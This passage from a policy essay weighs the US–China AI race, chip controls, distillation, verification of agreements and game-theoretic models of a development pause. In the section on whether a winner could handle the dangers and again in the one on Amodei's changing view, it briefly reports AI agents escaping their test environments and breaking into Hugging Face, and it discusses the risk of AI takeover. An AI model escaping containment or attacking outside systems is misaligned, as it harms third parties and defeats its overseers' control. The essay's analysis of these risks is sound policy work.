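Estimates in months are rougher but easier to interpret. Brookings, a Washington think tank, puts China's lag at several months or more. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a headline figure of up to nine months. The claim that America is ahead therefore looks stronger at the end of 2026 than it did in the summer, but its ability to stay far ahead is less secure because the measured gap has moved so much within a single year.

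The American advantage in computing power is much larger. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates it at about nine to one. Anthropic cites a study of company plans which found that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. The US government has tried to preserve this advantage since October 2022, when it introduced sweeping controls on chip exports. According to the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Washington's early concern about the misuse of AI in general turned into a concern about China, and policymakers came to pursue AGI at home while trying to slow China down.

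More computing power lets a country run more experiments and employ more AI researchers, but research doesn't speed up in proportion. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. The United States as a whole could also put about nine times as many AI systems to work in its economy and armed forces as China could, even if both countries' models were equally good.

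Parrack concludes from this that the United States can slow its research without falling behind China. It could give up a few months of its lead to make its systems safer and more secure, keep using its existing models, and still match China's research with a fraction of its own computing power. Jervis's point about vulnerability applies here, since a country with that much in reserve can survive being cheated for a while. The advantage that proponents cite to show that America can win therefore also makes an agreement less risky for it. Parrack's estimates are preliminary, though, and they assume that export controls hold.

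### Distillation and theft

A lead is also worth less if the rival can copy it. One way to do this is distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs so that it gains much of the stronger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. Reuters reported in *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) that the practice was spreading in China and could make American chip controls less effective. Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, according to AsiaOne's copy of the story (2026).

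It is hard to say how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Anthropic credits distillation, talented researchers and loopholes in the chip controls with keeping Chinese models close to American ones. It cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation the "back door" on which the country's laboratories depend. Anthropic says laboratories in China open thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models, and calls this industrial espionage. It is in a good position to see such accounts, but it has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its products.

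If distillation matters that much, the United States could widen its lead by stopping rivals from distilling its models. Anthropic thinks that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could together secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. But until that happens, every American advance also helps China, and racing faster widens the lead less than it seems to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, partly because followers can distil the leader's models.

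Theft could remove the lead altogether. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that experts generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five can hold off a well-resourced state. They doubt that a few months of quick fixes would get a company to level four or five. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if a rival can take most of it overnight. Aschenbrenner was equally worried about spies and wanted the government to lock down the laboratories. Slowing down might help prevent theft, because security work takes time that a company in a hurry may not want to spend.

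### Whether China is racing for superintelligence

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had warned about race rhetoric since 2018, saw little evidence that China was making a determined effort to reach AGI or superintelligence before the United States, and thought that Americans had largely constructed the race themselves. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, concluded more cautiously that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". The industrial policy described in the previous section fits this view, as does the Brookings account of Chinese national programmes, which are mainly about using AI in factories, hospitals, laboratories and public services.

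The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies. In September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence at the company's annual cloud computing conference. He said that AGI was certain and would be only the beginning. In the roadmap, AI first learns from people, then acts on their behalf, and finally improves itself until it surpasses them. Brookings reports that Alibaba intends to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years.

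The roadmap refutes the idea that nobody important in China is aiming for superintelligence, but it is weaker evidence of a national race. Wu was addressing customers and investors, who like ambitious plans, and he was describing a company's goal, not the government's. American executives have made similar announcements for years, and few people take them as statements of US policy. A better test would be whether Beijing pooled the country's scarce chips in one project, or gave AGI priority over the adoption targets it uses to judge local officials. Ó hÉigeartaigh's doubts still seem reasonable about the Chinese state, though they are harder to maintain about Chinese industry.

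Washington may not find that distinction reassuring. China's laboratories are close enough to the frontier for the country to change course quickly, and Anthropic argues that the Communist Party is highly motivated to make China the leading AI power. Chinese agencies have also long wanted AI for military purposes, according to Brookings. But a government that hasn't yet decided to race has less to give up by agreeing not to. If the sceptics are right, the United States could get a limit on development more easily now than after Beijing has committed to racing, and an American sprint might persuade Beijing to commit.

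### Whether the winner could deal with the dangers

Most serious proponents accept that advanced AI is dangerous. They think the leader is in the best position to handle the danger because it can slow down for a while without falling behind. Aschenbrenner wanted a comfortable lead partly so that the United States could use some of it to work on safety at the critical moment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe another reason for moving fast, which is that researchers may not learn how to make powerful models safe without having such models to study and to use as research assistants.

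*The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, argues that the assumption behind the race, that superintelligence would let its owner overpower another great power, also makes winning dangerous. If the assumption is true, China would have a motive to attack before the project was finished. A system able to defeat the Chinese armed forces might also be able to defeat its own developers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could use it against their own country's courts, legislature and voters. A proponent of the race can assume that superintelligence would be less powerful, which makes each of these risks smaller but also reduces the benefit of winning.

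Winning still might not be a disaster, because a system strong enough to defeat an enemy could also do what its makers want if they had trained it well. But they would have to train it well while racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers get half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Testing for dangerous behaviour also does little good unless the company can stop when it finds some, and racing makes stopping harder. They add that several possible catastrophes, such as a preventive war or misuse by a malicious owner, could happen even if the AI did exactly what its owner wanted.

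OpenAI stopped more than once in 2026, but only after things had gone wrong. That summer, its agents escaped from their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed at least one leading laboratory by weeks to months. A leader can therefore use part of its lead for safety. These delays also weaken the claim that a cautious company will lose the race, since a company that avoided such accidents might get further in the same time.

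The disagreement is then about how much time safety requires. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that many years are necessary. If the current lead is nine months or less, it is too short on either estimate. Amodei's estimate is close to the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes to secure, so if he is right, securing that lead might just be enough. Lifland thinks a deal with China is probably necessary, because the United States could win by a wider margin than anyone expects and still not have time to make the system safe.

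### Winning first and negotiating afterwards

Some proponents want to win partly to get a better agreement. Aschenbrenner thought an early treaty would be unstable, because either side could break out of it and gain a decisive lead within months. He proposed that the United States offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win, when China would have no better option. China would accept limits on the spread of dangerous AI, and in return it would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that America would leave it alone.

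Anthropic applies similar reasoning to the present. It supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety but believes the prospects for such talks "are best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". If the two countries had similar capabilities, companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. A long US lead would remove some of that pressure and give Washington something to offer or withhold.

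The point about pressure is convincing, at least for the leader. A government with a two-year lead can ask a company to spend six months on testing, which a government with a two-month lead probably can't do. It is much less certain that the weaker side would negotiate. Bauschard cites a warning from the research group FP Analytics that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American projects before the advantage became permanent. The leader would also be asking for trust when the other side had the least power to punish a broken promise.

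Waiting to negotiate until one side has a lead also poses a practical timing problem. Negotiating seems premature while the lead is small, and once it is large, waiting a little longer seems likely to bring better terms. A government that always follows this advice never makes the offer. Anthropic partly avoids the problem by supporting safety talks now, but proponents who would postpone all negotiation need to specify how large a lead is enough, and they seldom do.

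Measures meant to build a lead can also damage the talks that the lead is supposed to help. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry treated the proposal in Amodei's September essay as an attempt to contain China. The essay asked companies to slow down and asked Washington not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China. The ministry's hostility may have been partly for show, since China agreed to an incident channel with the United States the same month. That agreement suggests chip controls don't prevent low-stakes deals, though China might demand an end to the controls in exchange for a more ambitious one.

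### Rules postponed at home and abroad

The belief that one side can win could affect coordination even when no treaty is on offer, by discouraging governments from making rules at all. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for governments giving up safety rules because they think the rules would make them lose the race. This makes sense only if a short period of faster development brings a lasting lead, if regulation slows companies down much, and if the extra speed improves national security more than the lost safeguards harm it. He disputes all three, arguing for example that clear rules can reduce the uncertainty that keeps investors away.

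Abiri's main American example is the 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters in Congress warned that the country would otherwise lose the AI race to China, and the House of Representatives passed the measure as part of a larger bill. At the AI summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance had warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. Abiri argues that the same reasoning reduces international coordination to "toothless declarations of principle", since a government that sees its own rules as a handicap is unlikely to accept binding rules from abroad.

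The domestic example also shows the limits of the argument, because the Senate removed the moratorium from the bill by 99 votes to 1. Even legislators who wanted to beat China didn't accept that winning required it. Abiri's international claim is plausible but harder to test. Governments signed weak declarations on many subjects long before anyone talked about an AI race, and companies that dislike regulation have their own reasons to encourage talk of a race. Showing that politicians use the race as an argument against rules is easier than showing that they would have made the rules without it.

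The argument reappears whenever someone proposes to slow down. Four days after Amodei's September essay, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) dismissed the plan on these grounds and endorsed Trump's view that whoever wins AI wins. Amodei had never suggested that the United States should let China pass it.

### How Amodei's position changed

Amodei has publicly argued for winning the AI race since 2024, but he later changed part of his view. In September 2026 he wrote that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and he thought a more capable swarm of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

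His plan had three parts. Each leading company would give outside evaluators about as much access as employees have, and Anthropic committed to do this regardless of what the others did. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In his 2024 proposal, adversaries joined the arrangement after they had given up competing, but now he wanted to approach them while they were still competing.

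Amodei concluded that America could slow down by itself, but only by the length of the democracies' lead. Bauschard quotes the passage on China, in which Amodei agrees with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Amodei feared that Chinese projects would take risks that American companies were avoiding, and that if those projects succeeded, China could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones.

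Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) went further on domestic rules. He proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how quickly companies could use new models to build better ones. He suggested waiting 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help develop its successors. But he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He supported both coordination with China on safety and continued export controls, and praised the White House for setting up the incident hotline.

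Of his relevant beliefs, his estimate of the danger changed most. He also came to think extra time would be more useful, because the models of 2023 had been too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. His view of what China would do with a lead stayed the same. Greater fear of the technology was apparently enough to make him favour shared practices and talks with Beijing, but his fear of losing still ruled out a unilateral halt. He runs a company rather than a government, and some of his proposals would also burden his competitors, so his case shows only that one person can hold both fears and favour conflicting policies because of them.

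Lifland thinks Amodei should have gone further. Lifland's group estimates, from its modelling, that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. He would rather have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China raced anyway, the United States would resume, but as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland therefore agrees with Amodei that losing to China would be bad, and differs mainly in treating the race as a fallback if negotiations fail.

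Amodei's premises give him a strong reason to want such negotiations to succeed. If America can slow down only by the length of its lead, a Chinese commitment to slow down too would allow more time than any lead he expects. This holds only if China keeps its word, so in his September plan he made coordination with authoritarian governments depend on "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance".

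## The view that distrust and verification matter more than beliefs

Amodei's worry about verifying compliance would remain even if everyone thought AI was important and nobody expected to win a race. Suppose the leaders of the United States and China both expected AI to transform the world, feared losing control of it, and doubted their own side would win. They would have good reason to want an agreement, but each might still refuse one because they could not trust the other to comply.

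Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, thinks the two countries are already close to this position. Xiao, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that both worry about losing control of military AI, misuse of generative models and weak points in critical infrastructure, but that these concerns "have rarely translated into practical cooperation". In Xiao's view, both governments understand the risks, but neither trusts the other to act with restraint.

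### Why a promise to hold back is hard to believe

War is costly, so there is usually some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach it. One of his answers is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has reasons to misrepresent them. Another is the commitment problem, in which both sides know of a deal they would prefer to war, but at least one would gain by breaking it and nobody can force that side to keep it.

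Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers in a town without an effective sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers peace to a duel. Neither can rely on the other's promise of peace, even though they understand each other's motives perfectly. A threat to retaliate later doesn't help, because the victim may not survive to carry it out.

The problem gets worse as the advantage of striking first grows. Suppose state A would win a war 60% of the time if it attacked, but only 40% of the time if state B did. If war would do each side damage worth 15% of what they are fighting over, A will accept any share above 45%, and B will let A have up to 55%, so they can agree. If the damage to each side is only 5%, A demands at least 55% and B offers at most 45%, so under any split at least one of them prefers to attack. In general, a stable deal requires the advantage of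 striking first to be smaller than the combined damage from war. Fearon doubted that this advantage often rules out peace, and thought it more often makes other disputes harder to settle.

During a pause on AI development, resuming work in secret is the equivalent of shooting first. If a secret lead of a few months were decisive, the government that had kept its word would have no chance to retaliate.

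Fearon's later work suggests that the advantage would be smaller than that. He wrote a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from Perry World House and the research organisation RAND. To disarm a nuclear rival, he argues, an attacker would have to find every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden warhead, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse. Even perfect missile defences wouldn't stop a bomb smuggled into a city. Fearon doesn't discuss promises, but his argument implies that a cheated country would survive and could respond, which makes cheating less attractive. He takes no position on whether AI systems might escape human control, so his argument is reassuring only about conquest by another state.

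Leaders may not share Fearon's view. Karl Mueller, in the same volume, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe AGI can do, regardless of what it can actually do. Leaders who agreed with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence brings decisive power would face a severe commitment problem, while those who agreed with Fearon would face a mild one. The severity of the commitment problem therefore depends on how large leaders think the winner's advantage is, so it cannot fully replace beliefs as an explanation.

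### Inspections that reveal too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of cheating does not fully explain why arms control fails. A state that wants to prove its good behaviour can let inspectors in, and with enough inspection neither side has to trust the other. They ask why states so often refuse to do this.

In their model, one state might arm in secret and another tries to catch it. A deal must pass two tests. The first is that cheating must not pay, which requires

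δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

λ is the chance that a period of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the extra value the deal creates, which a cheater would lose. W is what the cheater could get once armed, V is what it gets when punished, k is the cost of arming, and δ is the weight it puts on the next period. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain. More inspection raises τ and therefore the expected loss.

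The second test is that inspection must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal. No deal is possible if the first test requires more openness than the second allows. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. Without it, a deal would always be possible in their model, however tempting cheating was, because enough inspection would deter it.

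Iraq is their clearest example. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. The office responsible for hiding the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to have overthrown. An inspection thorough enough to prove that the weapons were gone would also have shown Washington how to get to him. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

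Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships because these took years to build and spies could easily count them. They could not agree on limits for aircraft and armies, which would have required inspectors. Britain, for one, feared that inspectors would learn how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

The arms races that Coe and Vaynman examine account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. The trade-off may not have caused all of that arming, but it clearly mattered beyond a few isolated cases.

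The trade-off is worse when a weapon is small, quick to produce or hard to tell apart from civilian goods, so that inspectors have to look closely, and when the state keeps other secrets in the same places. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the RAND volume that AI meets both conditions, which puts it in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI can be nearly identical, and checking how a state uses a model might mean examining its algorithms, training data and plans for deployment. Vaynman and Volpe reject a nuclear-style inspectorate for AI because inspectors at a nuclear power station learn little about the rest of a country's armed forces, while AI inspectors could see other secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree to make military AI recognisable, for instance by running it on distinct hardware.

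Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, is more hopeful in another chapter. A chip can perform only a limited number of calculations per second, and few companies make the most advanced chips, so governments could track where those chips are and how much of their capacity has a known use. He thinks this could work for the most advanced AI systems, but not for the many smaller ones. He doubts that anyone could tell from outside what a data centre was computing, so inspectors would still need some access.

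The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different agreements. Inspectors enforcing a rule about military use need to know what a model is for, while those enforcing a limit on the largest training runs mainly need to account for chips. A moratorium may therefore be easier to verify than a rule about military use, even though it demands far more of governments.

### How long a pause could last

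Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long two rivals could sustain a pause that both wanted. In the main example, the follower is six months behind the leader and gets 81% of its progress from the leader's work. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. During a pause, both countries stop improving their models but keep installing chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. A government that cheats later in the pause can therefore advance faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up in secret if it began cheating at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it began after a year, and 5.7 months if it began after two years.

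That is also how long the leader has to notice and respond. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which monitoring can solve as follows:

1. A cheat that the other side catches in time ends up in a race and gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of this is about 32%.
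2. Each country gains 1.5 from pausing instead of racing, so it will spend at most 1.5 on monitoring.
3. At the assumed price, that much monitoring gives a 32% chance of detection only if there are at least 6.9 months in which to detect the cheating.
4. The time available falls below 6.9 months in month 18.9 of the pause, and from then on the necessary monitoring costs more than the pause is worth.

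The date moves a good deal when Gan changes the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause is sustainable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never sustainable |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Responding to a violation takes two months | 10.9 |
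| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never sustainable |

These dates are not forecasts, because Gan had no evidence for the payoffs and chose the price of monitoring for illustration. Gan's analysis is more useful for showing that a pause can become unstable even if neither side cheats and the gap between their models stays the same. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause between the United States and China, which is longer than any pause in the table. Limiting new chips would help, because growth in computing power shortens the time to respond.

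The model also understates the obstacles to agreement in two ways. When monitoring is just strong enough to deter cheating, a secret advance would still succeed 68% of the time, which few governments would find reassuring. Gan also treats monitoring only as an expense and leaves out the secrets it might reveal, so the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe would make the problem harder.

To deter cheating, detection also has to lead to a response. In Gan's model, a government that catches its rival cheating resumes development because that is in its interest. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (August 2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington tends to avoid confronting violations to protect the agreement, and keeps complying long after its opponents have stopped. If so, better monitoring of China would deter less than it does in the model.

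### Helping a rival by making AI safer

States may also refuse a deal that benefits them because it would benefit a rival more. Scholars call this the problem of relative gains. According to Xiao, the first question officials ask about any proposal is "Does it advantage the other side?"

Joint work on AI safety raises problems of trust because some safety techniques also make models more capable. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which improves both safety and performance. A country in the lead might worry that its rival would gain more from such work. Joint research could also expose secrets, especially in tests of whether a model can help someone build biological or nuclear weapons. A dishonest partner could also plant a back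 door in shared software.

These risks vary with the subject of the research, and Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification methods and shared protocols may be best suited to cooperation between rivals. The United States set a precedent in the early 1960s when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. These designs were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

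Concern about relative gains has not stopped American and Chinese scientists from working together. Researchers from the two countries collaborate more than those from any other pair of countries, and China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017. The two governments have cooperated much less, which suggests that the obstacle is more how officials weigh the risks than the research itself.

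### Who benefits from talk of a race

Another possibility is that the race is an excuse for policies that companies and officials want anyway, whatever they believe about AI.

Transformer has gathered much evidence that technology companies promoted the story of an AI race with China in Washington. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting uses such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese companies. Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI, which had won a $249 million defence deal in 2022. The day after attending Trump's inauguration, he took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win "the AI War". When California considered compulsory safety testing in 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's recommendations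 for Trump's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason to loosen copyright rules. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America called it an open secret that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

Anthropic and Nvidia used the same story to argue for opposite policies on chip exports, which is some evidence that companies often used the story to justify what they already wanted. But the two firms, like Amodei and Sacks, may sincerely disagree about how to win, and Transformer accepts that some advocates truly believe the story.

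The investigation does not identify an international agreement that lobbying prevented, or show that officials would have thought differently without the lobbying. China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI had alarmed people in American defence circles before companies started using the race as an argument against regulation. The investigation draws on a forthcoming paper that its author wrote with Transformer's editor, Ó hÉigeartaigh and a fourth researcher, so it comes partly from established critics of the race story. Transformer discloses that its main funder supported some of the think tanks that shaped the Biden administration's policy.

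If the investigation is right, beliefs still matter, because companies would have little reason to spend money spreading a story that changed nobody's mind. The story can also make cooperation politically risky for people who don't believe it. After Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI, the head of a lobbying group funded by Meta accused lawmakers like him of walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign.

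### The reply that beliefs come first

People who think beliefs matter most can answer that governments work on verification only once they want an agreement. Training inspectors and developing satellites and tamper-proof chips takes years, and a government that sees little danger in AI has no reason to pay for it. On this view, good verification is lacking partly because of what leaders believe.

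Gan's model supports this reply, because a country will spend no more on monitoring than it expects to gain from the pause. In one version, full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and the pause is sustainable from month 6.1 to month 10.4. With a 25% chance and the same monitoring cost, it is sustainable for only 0.1 months. A very high estimate of the danger can also make a pause unsustainable. In the first six months of the 75% version, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather tolerate cheating than resume development, so its threat to resume would not deter cheating.

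Governments also have to judge how much an inspection would reveal, and they can change their minds. Soviet leaders objected to inspections for years but accepted them in the 1980s after deciding the risk was smaller than their generals claimed.

Coe and Vaynman argue that a government's belief in its own superiority could not block a deal by itself, because even a government that expects to stay ahead should want to do so as cheaply as possible, and an agreement could preserve its lead for less money. This is a good argument about missiles, which earn nothing. It is weaker for AI, because models bring in revenue and speed up research, so a government that stops improving them saves money but gives up further gains in both.

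The other reply, that distrust is itself a belief, is correct, but the belief is about the other government rather than about AI. Persuading a president that AI is dangerous does nothing to show that China will keep its word. Some of the problem would also remain without distrust, since Fearon's gunslingers know each other's motives and still cannot make peace.

Distrust is not a complete explanation either. An analysis in *War on the Rocks* finds that states have managed arms control in tense periods as well as calm ones. According to New Books Network, Jane Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* even argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make agreements between adversaries possible.

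### Safety without much trust

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, proposes "AI safety in parallel", a form of cooperation that avoids most of these obstacles. Each country would make its own systems safer because that is in its own interest, whatever the other does. The two governments would meet to warn each other of new threats and share methods of testing for dangerous abilities, such as designing a pathogen or evading human control.

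Sheehan considers trust between the United States and China unrealistic and unnecessary. American officials need not believe a Chinese counterpart who claims to take a risk seriously, but a detailed conversation would show whether that person had thought about it. Without such contact, each side will assume that the other is ignoring safety to win. To address the problem of relative gains, Sheehan proposes sharing techniques that improve safety far more than capability. If a method made models 25% safer and 2% more capable, he thinks the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use it. He also opposes trading safety measures for looser chip controls, because a government that adopts the measures only as a concession is unlikely to implement them properly.

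The plan covers information exchange and perhaps some common practices, and the incident channel agreed in September 2026 fits it well. The plan would not support a pause, since both countries keep advancing the technology. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus and accepts that this approach may not be enough.

The plan needs little trust, but it depends heavily on beliefs about AI, because a government will test its models for its own sake only if it thinks they might be dangerous. A low estimate of the danger therefore explains a refusal to cooperate at this level much better than distrust does.

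### Predictions that separate the explanations

The two explanations lead to different expectations about when governments will cooperate and on what.

| Situation | If beliefs about AI are the main obstacle | If distrust and verification are the main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders become more afraid of AI, but monitoring stays the same | They accept more ambitious agreements | They hold more talks and pass more domestic rules, but accept no binding limits |
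| Monitoring becomes cheaper and reveals less, but leaders' views stay the same | Little changes | They reach agreements on whatever they can now check |
| Rivals choose which subjects to cover | They start with what they fear most | They start with what is easiest to check |
| Close allies discuss limits on AI | They hesitate much as rivals do | They agree far more readily than rivals do |
| Negotiations fail | They fail early, over whether limits are worthwhile | They fail late, over inspection and enforcement |

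If commercial interests are the real obstacle, we would expect policy to follow what companies want even when that conflicts with the official view of the race. American sales of Nvidia chips to China don't clearly support this prediction, because they also fit Sacks's view that winning is a matter of market share.

The first two rows would be the most informative, but fear and monitoring rarely change separately. A serious AI accident, for example, would frighten leaders and lead them to spend more on monitoring. It is easier to observe where negotiations fail, though governments can disguise their reasons. A government that doesn't want an agreement can demand inspections it knows the other side will reject, and a government that objects to inspection may be protecting something unrelated, as Iraq was. A better test is to take a government that has objected to inspection and offer it a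 method that reveals much less. If it then signs, its objection was probably genuine, but if it raises a new objection, it probably didn't want the agreement.

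## How each belief changes the incentive to cooperate

Even if the United States and China could each be sure that the other would keep its word, they might still fail to agree, because both have to prefer an agreement to carrying on without one. That preference depends on what each expects from AI, and formal models can show which expectations matter and how strong they have to be.

### Mutual optimism

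Research on the causes of war explains how confidence can prevent a deal. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". Fearon illustrates this with two states dividing $100, each of which would lose $20 by fighting over it. If each has an even chance of winning, war is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. If each is certain it would win, war seems worth $80 to each, and no split of $100 can give both that much.

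Mutual optimism means that the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 100%. A small excess doesn't rule out a deal, because fighting would hurt both sides, which leaves some room for compromise. With Fearon's numbers, a deal becomes impossible only when the estimates add up to more than 140%.

If both sides expect to win a war, at least one must be wrong, and it is not obvious why sensible leaders would make that mistake. Nationalism might make them overrate their own soldiers, or their analysts might draw different conclusions from the same facts because war is complicated. Fearon doesn't count either explanation as fully rational, since perfectly rational people with the same information should arrive at the same estimate. The remaining explanation is that each side keeps secrets about its own strength. But a rational leader would realise that the rival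 has secrets too, and would become less confident on learning that the rival also expects to win.

Some political scientists doubt that mutual optimism can cause war between rational states. They argue that in many formal models, war breaks out only because the rules of the game leave the players no way to back down. Slantchev and Tarar defend the older view that mutual optimism can cause such wars. The dispute matters less for AI policy, because a leader whose confidence comes from patriotism or poor analysis can turn down a deal as firmly as a rational leader can. Honest disagreement is also likely, since published measures of the gap between American and Chinese models vary enough to support very different estimates.

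### An example with numbers

The following example applies this idea to an AI race. It is only an illustration, with numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Winning safely is worth 1 to a country. Losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe costs C. A race ends in catastrophe with probability r, and otherwise the country wins with probability p. Racing is therefore worth

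(1 − r)(1 − (1 − p)W) − rC

If both sides keep an agreement, they avoid the catastrophe and each has an even chance of coming first, so the agreement is worth 1 − W/2 to each. The example leaves out cheating.

| Chance of winning (p) | Winner's advantage (W) | Cost of catastrophe (C) | Risk of catastrophe (r) | Value of racing | Value of agreement | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 15% | 0.275 | 0.50 | Sign |
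| 80% | 1 | 1 | 15% | 0.53 | 0.50 | Refuse |
| 80% | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 | Refuse |
| 80% | 1 | 5 | 15% | −0.07 | 0.50 | Sign |
| 80% | 0.7 | 1 | 15% | 0.58 | 0.65 | Sign |

The top two rows differ only in how confident the leaders are of winning. Both sign if they think the odds are even, and both refuse if each sees their own chance as 80%. A leader switches from signing to refusing at about 76.5%. Without any danger, the switch would come at 50%, so anyone who thought they were slightly ahead would refuse. If a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good, even a leader who is certain of winning gets only 0.10 from racing, and so signs.

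One confident leader is enough to block an equal deal, but an unequal deal could still satisfy both sides. Suppose both leaders agree that one has an 80% chance of winning and the other has 20%. Racing is then worth 0.53 to the favourite and 0.02 to the underdog. An agreement has a total value of 1 to divide when W is 1, so they could agree on terms that gave the favourite a 60% chance of coming first. If both leaders put their own chances at 80%, each needs at least 0.53, or 1.06 in total, so no terms satisfy both. With these numbers, a deal becomes impossible only when their estimates of their own chances add up to more than about 153%.

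*The IAEA Solution*, an analysis of technology competition between great powers, describes an unequal deal in which the country that is behind gives up one type of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When coming first is very valuable, whether such a deal can prevent a race depends on how far ahead the leader is.

In the model, a number k multiplies all the payoffs and is low for a leader who believes AI matters little. Negotiating subtracts a fixed 0.05 from each side's payoff. At even odds, agreement beats racing by 0.225k, so negotiating is worthwhile only if k is above about 0.22. A leader who puts k at 0.2 declines, but would lose only 0.005 by signing, so a small favour from an ally would change the decision. For the leader who expects to win with 80% probability, signing lowers the expected payoff by 0.056 when k is 0.2 and by 0.35 when k is 10. Believing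 that AI is important therefore strengthens a leader's existing preference between agreement and racing, and turns a refusal into an acceptance only when the obstacle was the effort of negotiating.

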